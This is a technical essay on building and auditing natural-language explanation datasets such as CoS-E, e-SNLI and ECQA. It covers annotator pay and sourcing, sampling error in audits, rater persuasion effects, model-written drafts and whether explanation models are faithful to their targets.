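In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (In These Times), Krista Pawloski, another worker, recalls that requesters could refuse to pay without consequences. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. These conditions probably affected the corpora, because a worker who may not be paid has little reason to spend an extra minute on a careful explanation or to risk pointing out that an item makes no sense.

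### Other sources of annotators

Prolific has the best published evidence among the remaining marketplaces. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) calculated that each participant who gave high-quality data cost them $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. CloudResearch recruited through Mechanical Turk, so its figure may no longer apply.

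Gordon and colleagues likewise found that platforms with their own panels had better data than those that pay other companies for participants, and cost less when only good data was counted. However, Prolific, which runs such a panel, paid for the study. Some earlier comparisons have the same weakness, since members of Prolific and CloudResearch wrote them, as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes.

In a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such a check can show that a person is present, but not that the person wrote the explanation.

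Managed pools consist of people a company has already selected. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers hired 424 fact-checkers from Prolific's pool of experienced "AI taskers" at £15 an hour. They still reviewed the submissions by hand and excluded people who failed attention checks.

Managed work can also be rushed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found that the median wage was $15 an hour and that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a target time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. A team that hires through a vendor should therefore ask what the annotators earn, how long they get per item and who trains them.

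In-house staff are the easiest to verify and train. They can be inexpensive for a small project. The graduate students who rated explanations for Huang and colleagues cost 50 cents a rating. But even at 50 cents each, half a million explanations would cost $250,000. Unsupervised staff can also use a chatbot as easily as anyone else.

None of these comparisons measured the quality of written explanations. Before committing its budget, a team can give the same items to a few people from each source, then have someone grade the explanations without knowing where they came from.

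## Auditing a finished corpus

A team that plans to train on a corpus has to check the explanations, whether it hired the writers or downloaded the files. For example, the worst faults in CoS-E, the corpus of commonsense questions that includes the punctured basketball, are easy to find, yet researchers kept using it for years after others had described them.

### How CoS-E went wrong

For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the explanations on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a question with its correct answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the correct answer rather than a model's prediction, so the workers were explaining why an answer was right, as e-SNLI's workers were.

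Annotators first highlighted relevant words in the question and then wrote a brief explanation based on them. Wiegreffe and Marasović compared the controls on the two corpora and found that CoS-E's were much looser.

| Control | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | Three tokens | Four words |
| Highlighting | Different rules for each label | At least one word of the question |
| Content | Different rules for each label; the explanation had to make sense on its own and could not copy either sentence | Could not be just a piece of the question or the answer choices |
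| Formulas | 56 templates, with new explanations for close matches | One published example of a template |
| Checks after collection | 1,000 explanations graded by hand | Unspecified |
| Explanations per item | One for training items, three for the rest | One |

The minimum length was slightly stricter than e-SNLI's, but it did not help much. In version 1.11 of CoS-E, the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", which has exactly four words, appears with 529 of the 10,962 questions, including one that asks where a teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test. Another 522 questions have some version of "this word is the most relevant", and 134 have "health complications", which is only two words long and should have failed the length check. Together, these three explanations account for almost 11% of the corpus. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one worker probably pasted in the sentence about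 rivers.

Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were noisy but considered them good enough for their purpose, mainly to help a model answer the questions. Salesforce offers both raw and cleaned-up files on its download page, *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset*, and says the original experiments used the raw ones. It also warns of a bias inherited from the questions, which more often use female pronouns in negative contexts. Salesforce archived the page in June 2025, so the files are now read-only.

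Counting identical explanations is the easiest audit, and it would have exposed the rivers sentence at once. Even someone reading 100 random explanations by hand would have had about a 96% chance of seeing it at least twice. But counting can't catch a bad explanation that appears only once. For example, "american horror comedy film directed" is the explanation for why "cooties" is the answer to a question about what Little Sarah thought boys had.

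Catching that sort of error takes a person or a model that can judge the text. Researchers have audited explanation corpora in several such ways. None of the audits described here measures faithfulness to a target model, because the people who wrote the explanations were not describing a model.

### Hand grading and sample size

For *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers to grade 100 explanations from each of several corpora. Five raters saw each explanation with its input and label, and judged whether it supported the label. An explanation counted as good if most of them approved. Every batch of ten included a question with a known answer, and if a rater got it wrong, someone else graded the batch. The raters approved 78% of the explanations from e-SNLI and only 16% of those from CoS-E.

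Results from a sample have a margin of error. If a share p of n randomly chosen explanations is wrong, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.62% in 1,000 e-SNLI explanations. The margin is 1.96 · √(0.0962 · 0.9038 / 1000), or about 1.8 percentage points, which puts the rate for the whole corpus between 7.8% and 11.4%. With 100 explanations, the margin would have been 5.8 points and the range 3.8% to 15.4%. Reducing it to one point would take about 3,340 explanations. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference, so a sample of 1,000 is about as informative for half a million explanations as for 50,000. (The formula is for right-or-wrong grades. Camburu and colleagues also gave partial marks, which can only make the margin smaller.)

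The margins of error for the grades that Narang and colleagues collected are about eight percentage points for e-SNLI and seven for CoS-E. A sample of 100 is therefore large enough to show that one corpus is far worse than the other, but it could easily miss an improvement of five points.

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, and other errors can be larger. The 100 CoS-E explanations came from the development set, the 1,221 questions set aside for checking models during training. The rivers sentence appears 119 times there, compared with about 59 expected if the corpus had been divided at random. The development set is therefore somewhat worse than the rest of the corpus, but the extra copies make up only about 5% of it and can't explain a score as low as 16%.

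The e-SNLI audit reports a total error rate of 9.62%, which seems too low given its rates for the three labels, 19.55%, 9.38% and 7.26%. Those rates average 12.1%, and the total for a random sample should be close to that average because the corpus has about the same number of pairs for each label. The total could be 9.62% only if entailment pairs, which had the most errors, made up less than a fifth of the sample. Either the sample was unbalanced or Camburu and colleagues calculated the total in some other way, and the true rate may be nearer 12%.

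The two audits of e-SNLI also differ by more than chance would explain. The corpus's creators marked explanations against a list of required arguments and found about 90% correct, while crowd workers made a general judgement and rated 78% good. A grade of good or bad also doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation.

### Background knowledge and leaked answers

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) checked whether free-text explanations add background knowledge that helps a reader understand the answer, and whether they leak the answer, meaning that a reader could pick the right option without seeing the question. For a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee, the explanation "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" does both.

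One of the researchers sorted every explanation in the development set of CoS-E 1.11, and three others checked 100 of them.

| | Leaks the answer | Does not leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 82 (6.7%) | 59 (4.8%) |
| Adds no background knowledge | 547 (44.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

More than 88% of the explanations add no background knowledge. About half of those reveal the answer, as "discount shop retail shop" does for a question about where to find a cheap book. The rest are not useful, and more than a fifth of them are copies of the rivers sentence, which Sun and colleagues thought suited only one question in the set.

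These counts have no sampling error because they cover the entire development set, but they depend on what someone considers background knowledge. When Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers about the first 120 explanations, the workers found background knowledge in 30%. In another test, workers saw the original explanation beside one the researchers had made by turning the question and answer into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." Asked which they would give to someone without the necessary knowledge, such as a child, they chose the original for only 3 of 100 questions and neither explanation for 92. The estimates of 3%, 12% and 30% all point to a poor corpus, but anyone comparing two corpora has to ask the same question about both.

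This audit doesn't check whether the background knowledge is true. Sun and colleagues also point out that leaking the answer isn't always a fault, since a good explanation may naturally state it. Workers judged that 83% of the explanations in ECQA, a more carefully made set for the same questions, leaked the answer, compared with 43% in CoS-E. They also found background knowledge in 86% of ECQA's explanations. Leaks matter, however, when a model is given the explanation before it answers.

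### Explanations as arguments

An explanation can contain relevant knowledge and still fail to support its conclusion. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked for this problem in e-SNLI, WorldTree and QASC, a set of science questions each explained with two facts.

For e-SNLI they used only entailment pairs. They took the premise and the explanation as assumptions and the hypothesis as the conclusion, translated each sentence into formal logic, and checked whether the conclusion had to be true if the assumptions were. In one pair, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation, "A violin is an instrument", becomes

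∀x (violin(x) → instrument(x))

or "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". The conclusion follows, and it would not follow without the explanation.

A harder case is the WorldTree question of which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. These facts leave open whether the environment also affects inherited characteristics. Valentino and colleagues generously read the last fact as "affects only acquired characteristics", but the argument still lacked a step linking changes in the environment to the environment itself, so they recorded it as missing a plausible premise.

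| Result | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with nothing redundant | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Valid, with redundant statements | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| Invalid, missing a plausible premise | 39% | 22% | 18% |
| Invalid, logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% |
| All invalid | 61% | 75% | 37% |

These figures are rough. Valentino and colleagues say they sampled 100 items from each corpus, but the percentages fit samples of about 50, such as 19 invalid explanations out of 51 for e-SNLI. A sample that small would give a margin of error of 13 points. The two annotators also chose the same category for only 72% of the items they both assessed.

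The results can't be used to rank the writers either. WorldTree, the only one of the three made without crowd workers, had a higher share of invalid explanations than e-SNLI, but its questions are harder and its explanations average six sentences instead of one, which leaves more room for a missing step.

A valid argument can also be a useless explanation. Camburu and colleagues removed the formula "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" from e-SNLI because it was uninformative, but it is valid, since the hypothesis follows from the premise and the claim that the premise implies it. An explanation that leaves out an obvious step may be invalid even though every reader understands it. The audit also relies on the answer key being correct. One QASC item asks what group of animals chordates belong to, and the official answer is vertebrates. Vertebrates are a kind of chordate, not the reverse, so no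 true explanation could support that answer.

### Whether human highlights are enough for a model

The audit by Carton and colleagues comes closest to testing faithfulness because it involves running a model. The e-SNLI highlights scored 0.77 for sufficiency with RoBERTa, where 1 means the model's confidence in its label doesn't drop when its input is only the highlighted words.

They repeated the test with three other kinds of model. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers, even though RoBERTa was usually the most accurate. With some datasets, the scores also kept changing during training long after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off. The highlights were the same throughout, so a sufficiency score depends on the model as well as the corpus.

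A high score may even come from a blank page. One of the datasets marks personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia, and in a harmless comment there is nothing to highlight. The empty highlight for "makes sense . have a good one ." scored 0.971, because the model labels a text "no attack" even when it contains no words. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each highlight with an empty one:

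normalised sufficiency = (S_highlight − S_empty) / (1 − S_empty)

where S is the sufficiency score. For the harmless comment, the two scores are identical and the result is 0.

Carton and colleagues also trained a new copy of RoBERTa on highlighted words alone. For e-SNLI, it was more accurate than the copy trained on full sentences. The highlights add information about the label, because workers could not mark any premise words in a neutral pair, so a missing premise shows that the pair is neutral. Carton and colleagues suggest that such differences between labels contributed to the higher accuracy.

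Even a high score would show only that the marked words are enough for RoBERTa to reach the same label. RoBERTa may rely on other words when given the full text.

### Whether explanations help a model do the task

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, propose judging free-text explanations by how much they improve a model's answers. Let A(train, test) be the model's accuracy, with a plus sign if it receives the human explanations at that stage and a minus sign if it does not. Their score is

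TREU = [A(+, +) − A(−, −)] + [A(−, +) − A(−, −)]

The first bracket is the gain for a model that has explanations in both training and testing, and the second is the gain for a model that has them only in testing, which is a common way to measure simulatability. Here the model is trying to predict the correct answer, so the score doesn't measure how any target model works.

Yao and colleagues found that giving the language model T5 explanations from version 1.0 of CoS-E during both training and inference raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 87.8%. With explanations from ECQA, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 98.9%. They concluded that explanations can help a model even when people consider them poor.

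Sun and colleagues ran the same comparisons on version 1.11. T5's accuracy was 57.0% without explanations, 78.5% with explanations in both training and testing, and 46.1% with explanations only in testing. The score is therefore 0.215 − 0.109, or about 0.11. The explanations improved T5's accuracy only when it had also been trained with them.

The model mostly learned to find the answer in the explanations. After training on all of them, it answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly when the explanation leaked the answer, but only 58% when the explanation neither leaked it nor added background knowledge. If the questions in each group were equally hard, leaks account for about 95% of the total gain. Explanations that added knowledge without leaking the answer did help, with an accuracy of 71%, but there were only 59 of them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanations are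 good, because explanations that only stated the answer would also produce it.

The score also depends on how researchers present the explanation to the model. Yao and colleagues found that ECQA's explanations helped a T5 model that had not seen explanations in training, but Sun and colleagues found that they reduced such a model's accuracy from 57.0% to 53.3%. Both teams used the same size of T5 and the same questions but formatted the input differently.

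### What disagreement between annotators means

Two people can explain the same answer well in completely different words, so agreement is an unreliable sign of quality, though auditors often treat it as one. For the basketball question, one person might write that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, and another that a punctured ball goes flat. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share, would be close to 0 for this pair.

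Narang and colleagues report a BLEU score of 22.5 between different workers' explanations in e-SNLI. When they wrote their own explanations for CoS-E questions and compared them with the workers', the score was 0.51. Low scores like these may mean that some writers were careless or that the items have several good explanations. To find out which, someone has to grade each explanation without comparing it with the others.

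| | Most explanations are good | Most explanations are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | There is one obvious reason | Workers are copying or using a formula |
| Different wording | There are several good reasons, or several ways to put one | Workers are careless, or the task is unclear |

By this test, much of the variety in e-SNLI is harmless, because raters approved 78% of its explanations. They approved only 16% of those in CoS-E, where the low agreement mostly reflects bad explanations, as Narang and colleagues confirmed by reading them. Similarity to the CoS-E explanations would therefore be a misleading goal. A model the researchers trained on CoS-E scored 5.17 for similarity to the workers' explanations, ten times as high as the researchers' own explanations, probably because it had learned the corpus's quirks.

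Some poor explanations may come from careful workers who had to defend an answer they doubted. One CoS-E question asks where a human can find clothes that aren't pants. The official answer is "dress shop", but "on planet earth" is also an option and is hard to fault. Checking whether the poor explanations cluster on certain questions or on certain workers shows which are probably at fault.

Disagreement among raters also needs careful interpretation. When Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers whether CoS-E explanations leaked the answer, agreement was only 0.30 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters. When workers instead guessed the answer from the explanation, agreement rose to 0.73. Deciding what counts as a leak was evidently harder than picking an answer, so rewriting the first question was a higher priority than replacing the raters.

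Telling carelessness from variety requires at least two explanations of the same item, and CoS-E has only one.

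## Improving a corpus: rating, editing and model-written drafts

A team that finds bad explanations in a corpus can discard them, correct them or collect new ones. An editor can fix clumsy wording, but an explanation that is irrelevant to the question, such as "rivers flow trough valleys" for why a teacher wants quiet during a test, has to be discarded or replaced.

### Rating and editing

Wiegreffe and Marasović call the simpler approach collect-and-judge. A team gathers candidate explanations from crowd workers or a program, has other workers rate each one, and drops those with low scores. It can publish the scores of the rest so that later users can apply a stricter cut-off. For eQASC, a set of science questions, researchers used a program to extract about ten two-fact explanations per question, then had crowd workers check them.

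Rating doesn't help when every candidate for an item is bad. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collect-and-edit, in which workers rewrite the candidates instead of just scoring them. This saves items that the team would otherwise lose, and a second person's wording dilutes the first writer's habits. The main evidence they cite comes from Bowman and colleagues, who collected new hypotheses for sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. Workers who edited an existing hypothesis left fewer annotation artifacts than workers who wrote one from scratch. That result may not carry over to explanations. Editing can also reintroduce familiar artifacts, as it did with many of the workers who revised sentence pairs for WANLI.

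Editing also has to fix the right fault. Brassard and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make CoS-E explanations more fluent, without giving it any context that might have led it to add information. They took the majority of five people's ratings for each explanation, and did the same for ECQA explanations and for ones GPT-3.5 wrote itself.

| Explanations | Overall (1 to 5 stars) | Well written | New information (0 to 3) |
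|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 1.89 | 34% | 0.32 |
| CoS-E after fluency editing | 2.06 | 72% | 0.42 |
| ECQA | 3.05 | 57% | 1.29 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 3.20 | 97% | 1.00 |

Editing for fluency doubled the share of well-written explanations but added less than a fifth of a star to the overall score. Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall score from the other ratings. The rating for new information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, and the rating for good writing accounted for 7%. Editors of a corpus like CoS-E therefore need to see the question and supply the missing reason.

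### Two repairs: e-SNLI-VE and ECQA

*e-SNLI-VE* corrected labels as well as explanations. An earlier dataset had replaced the written premises of SNLI, the collection behind e-SNLI, with the photographs they described, but the workers who wrote the hypotheses had never seen those photographs. For example, a caption may not say whether a crowd is outdoors, so the hypothesis that it is outdoors was labelled neutral, even though the photograph clearly shows that it is true. About 31% of the neutral labels were wrong, compared with about 1% of the others.

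The team collected new labels and explanations on Mechanical Turk for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Three workers labelled and explained each pair, following e-SNLI's rule that an explanation must use at least half of the highlighted words. Each batch of ten pairs included one that three of the researchers had independently given the same label, and workers could not submit the batch until they had labelled that pair correctly. The team dropped the roughly 5% of pairs that received three different labels.

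In a sample of 150 pairs, the error rate had fallen to 12%. The researchers attributed 12 of the 18 remaining errors to ambiguous pairs and six to the workers. Only about 62% of the pairs were still neutral.

The team also graded 100 of the new explanations, giving partial marks to those that mentioned only some of the necessary points, and found them 83.5% relevant. In an earlier check of 100 pairs, it had judged 57% of the old e-SNLI explanations relevant to the photographs. One that failed was "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which makes sense only beside the original caption. The new explanations are probably better, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier check gave no partial marks, left out wrongly labelled pairs and was not limited to the neutral class.

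The team did not edit the training set, so an explanation model trained on it would have learned from neutral labels that were wrong almost a third of the time, and from explanations that justified those wrong labels. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that critics still considered the dataset poor for training because of artifacts, and they expect that having people edit the whole dataset would have helped. The e-SNLI-VE team released an updated version in 2021.

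*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal et al., 2021) replaced the CoS-E explanations altogether with a new set, ECQA. Annotators had to give facts that supported the correct answer and facts that ruled out the others. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the answer is "meow". The CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". The ECQA explanation is that cats communicate by meowing, and not by sleeping all day or shedding fur.

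The raters recruited by Brassard and colleagues found that 96% of ECQA's explanations showed the difference between the answers, compared with 1% of CoS-E's. But some ECQA explanations reject the other answers without giving a reason. For a question about the result of applying for a job, the explanation says only that applying "may not result in the other options". Even when instructions require annotators to reject the alternatives, someone has to check that they gave a reason.

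### Models as writers, people as judges

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues used GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, to write explanations. Crowd workers, who usually write the explanations themselves, only judged them. The source of each explanation is therefore known, unlike in a corpus where some workers secretly used a chatbot.

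GPT-3 received 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by a new item with its correct answer, and wrote an explanation for the new item. Its explanations depended heavily on the quality of the examples. When these came from CoS-E, GPT-3 sometimes reproduced the sentence about rivers and valleys, so the researchers wrote their own explanations for the 115 items they drew the examples from.

GPT-3 generated five drafts per item. For the first, it chose the most probable word at each step, and for the other four it picked words with some randomness. Three workers marked each draft as acceptable or not. All three accepted the first draft for 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs. They all accepted at least one of the five drafts for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. For almost half the sentence pairs, no draft satisfied all three workers, and rating alone could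 not have produced one that did.

The researchers then trained a smaller language model, the filter, to predict the workers' verdicts. Given the item, the answer and a draft, it estimates the probability that the draft is acceptable. The draft with the highest estimate becomes the explanation. All three workers had accepted the filter's choice for 59.9% of new commonsense questions, compared with 52.0% for the draft to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability and 30.6% for a draft picked at random.

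Workers also compared GPT-3's explanations with crowd-written ones for 250 items from each corpus. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of votes for GPT-3 and the second is the percentage for the crowd. The remaining votes were ties.

| GPT-3's method | Against CoS-E | Against ECQA | Against e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same corpus | 44.8 to 20.3 | 34.4 to 52.7 | 24.8 to 63.6 |
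| Examples by the researchers | 78.9 to 7.2 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 40.7 to 49.6 |
| Examples by the researchers, plus the filter | 93.5 to 2.9 | 70.1 to 19.9 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

CoS-E was easy to beat. Beating ECQA would mean more, but that result is shaky because the workers agreed little more than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05). They also didn't see the wrong answers, so ECQA's refutations of them looked like padding. The crowdsourced explanations still won in the comparison with e-SNLI, whose creators had imposed much stricter rules.

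The method is cheap to extend. Workers earned 20 cents for judging the five drafts of an item, so collecting three judgements per draft for about 1,000 items cost roughly $600 before fees. A filter trained on one judgement per draft did nearly as well. Once the filter is trained, new explanations need no further human work, whereas each additional item in a handwritten corpus costs as much as the last.

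None of this made the explanations faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues separately had GPT-3 answer the questions itself, and it got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions right. Its explanations of the correct answers were, on average, just as acceptable for the questions it had got wrong as for those it had got right, so it could argue well for an answer it would not have given. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that such explanations were not faithful enough for real use.

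Later models came closer to matching careful human writers. Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain the same questions about causes and results that their crowdworkers had explained. Its explanations averaged 4.21 stars, just below the crowd's 4.32. They also scored slightly higher than ECQA's, as the earlier table shows, although ECQA's contained more new information.

Models can also do some of the rating. Brassard and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between GPT-4o's ratings and the majority verdict of five people. Two human raters plus a model reached a correlation of 0.83 with that verdict, compared with 0.89 for three human raters. They recommend using models during development and people for the final evaluation. Their tests date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

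### When raters reward persuasion

A filter trained on human approval will favour explanations that people find persuasive, even when they support a bad answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such text can sway people. It used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half from CommonsenseQA, the source of the CoS-E questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the correct answer was plausible and another that it was implausible, and did the same for one wrong answer.

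Participants on Prolific rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument. The table gives the average change.

| Arguments shown | Social questions: correct answer | Social questions: wrong answer | CommonsenseQA: correct answer | CommonsenseQA: wrong answer |
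|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and, surprisingly, correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Together, these effects cut the gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers by more than 40%. The overall change after supporting arguments was statistically significant for CommonsenseQA but fell just short of significance for the social questions (p = 0.069).

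The study suggests that raters would have trouble noticing a bad explanation, because reading it changes their view of the answer it defends. It doesn't prove that raters choose bad explanations, since the participants rated answers rather than explanations. Replacing the raters with language models would not solve the problem. When Palta and colleagues gave 17 models the same task, supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings.

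Asking raters more specific questions offers some protection. Wiegreffe and colleagues, in a separate study of quality, had workers judge whether an explanation was true before showing them the question. Brassard and colleagues asked raters which answer an explanation supported. A team could also mix in well-written explanations of wrong answers and count how often each rater approves them. This check would not work if the instructions told raters to assume the given answer is correct, as Wiegreffe and colleagues' did to keep disputes about the answer out of the ratings.

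### Several explanations, contrasts and deliberate mistakes

If a corpus has only one explanation per item, a model that gives a different good reason scores lower when researchers compare its text with the corpus. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations wherever people can reasonably differ.

They also suggest asking annotators why an answer is right rather than a specific alternative, or having them explain the other labels as well. In 2021 they knew of no free-text corpus built this way, although ECQA's refutations come close.

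Bad explanations can show a model what to avoid. A team that has rated or edited its corpus already has some in its rejected candidates and unedited versions. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) used language models to write wrong explanations deliberately. For each social media post, a model wrote one explanation for the correct label and one for each incorrect label. Each pair set the explanation for the correct label, as the preferred text, against one of the others, as the rejected text. A post with three possible labels, such as hateful, offensive and normal, therefore gave two pairs. Further training on these pairs raised the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text.

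With 256 posts per label from HateXplain, this training raised one model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classified the posts, from 0.58 to 0.64. A related method that marked each explanation as good or bad, without pairing them, did not help. Nghiem and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers compare the explanations of two models trained this way. They did not include models trained without the wrong explanations in that comparison, so the study does not show that the training improved the explanations.

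The choice of wrong explanations also determines what a model can learn from them. The wrong explanations in SMARTER justify the wrong label, so a model can learn from them to match its reasons to its label. To learn which reasons a target model used, it would need examples that pair the right label with a sensible reason the target did not use. For the film-review classifier that relies on star ratings, one such reason would be "the reviewer praises the cast". Someone would have to test the classifier to confirm that it did not use that reason.

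### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A team can also keep all its data and let training decide whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did this for labels. Their method assumes that an annotator sometimes labels carefully and sometimes guesses. The probability that annotator i gives item Q the label y is

P(y | Q, i) = β_i · P_model(y | Q) + (1 − β_i) / K

where P_model is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the label, K is the number of possible labels, and β_i is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for complete reliability. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together, using only the labels and the annotators' IDs.

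The formula limits how much an unreliable annotator can change the model. Compared with ordinary training, the pull of each label is multiplied by

β_i · P_model / (β_i · P_model + (1 − β_i) / K)

Suppose there are three labels, and an annotator picks one to which the model gives a probability of 5%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label keeps about 57% of its usual influence on training. If the reliability is 0.1, the label keeps less than 2%, because it was probably a guess.

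Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real annotators. On the three where annotator quality varied widely, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, and it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. They had deliberately combined the most and least accurate annotators in these datasets, so the gain might be smaller with an ordinary crowd. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

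Ghiasvand and colleagues have not tried REALM on explanations, and they note that it does not cover open-ended text. The formula requires a fixed list of labels from which a careless annotator might guess, and no such list exists for written explanations. REALM could be used on workers' ratings of explanations, but its reliability estimates are weaker when there are only two options, such as acceptable and unacceptable. In one simulated two-option task, it estimated the reliability of an annotator who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28.

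REALM treats disagreement between raters as error, but two careful raters may disagree about how good an explanation is. If most raters favour persuasive text, the method would probably learn their preference and treat the one rater who doesn't share it as less reliable.

### Which methods could improve faithfulness

None of the studies above gave annotators or raters evidence of how a target model reached its outputs, so their gains are in plausibility or label accuracy. With such evidence, several of the methods could also help make explanations more faithful to the model. For instance, a rater who had seen the film-review classifier respond to the score alone could reject an explanation that mentions only the cast.

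| Method | Fault it repairs | Could it improve faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect-and-judge | Careless or irrelevant explanations | Yes, if raters see tests of the target model |
| Collect-and-edit | Missing reasons, and possibly annotation artifacts | Yes, if editors see tests of the target model |
| Editing for fluency | Poor grammar and wording | No |
| New explanations under stricter rules | Explanations that are too poor to edit or don't fit the input | Only if annotators see how the target model behaves |
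| Model-written drafts with human ratings | The cost of writing by hand, and weak crowd-written text | Not through human approval alone; tests of the target model would have to select the drafts |
| Several explanations per item | One good reason treated as the only one | Indirectly, by giving such tests more candidates to choose from |
| Contrastive explanations | An unstated alternative answer | Only if the contrast comes from a change that switches the target model's output |
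| Deliberately wrong explanations | No examples of what to avoid | Yes, if they include sensible reasons that the target model did not use |
| REALM | Unreliable annotators | No; researchers have tested it only on labels |

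## Training an explanation model and testing it against its target

Cleaning a corpus gives an explanation model better sentences to imitate, but only tests on the trained model can show whether its explanations are true of the target. The networks trained on e-SNLI are a good place to start because they cover two ways of connecting the explanation to the decision.

### Predict then explain, or explain then predict

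The first e-SNLI network picks a label and then explains it. The decoder receives the label as the first word of the explanation, using the correct label during training and the classifier's choice afterwards. Training minimizes α times the label loss (L_label) plus 1 − α times the explanation loss (L_explanation). The explanation loss is much larger because it is summed over every word. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, L_label is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. If the decoder gives each word of a ten-word explanation a probability of 0.1, L_explanation is about 23. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

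Training the network to explain its labels barely reduced its accuracy, from 84.01% of test pairs labelled correctly to 83.96%. Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations for the first 100 test items by hand. The network labelled 80 of these items correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct, counting partial marks.

They then reversed the order, so that one network reads the two sentences and writes an explanation, and a second, trained separately, picks a label from the explanation alone. Another version added attention, which lets the decoder focus on different input words as it writes.

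| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

Explaining first lowered label accuracy by a little over two points and produced far better explanations. With samples this small, each figure for the explanations has a margin of error of about ten points. The networks also differed in more than the order. Camburu and colleagues chose the first network for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted the workers' words, and they didn't add attention to the first. Attention alone accounts for about 14 of the 30 points between the first row and the last.

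Camburu and colleagues thought that generating the explanation first gives more reason to trust that a correct label rests on the right reasons. The label depends on the explanation in this design, since the second network receives only the explanation. But it may depend more on the explanation's stock phrasing than on its content. A sentence that begins "Just because" indicates a neutral pair whatever follows, and another network could predict the label from a worker's explanation almost 97% of the time. The first network could therefore predict a label, generate the matching stock phrase and complete it with an irrelevant reason.

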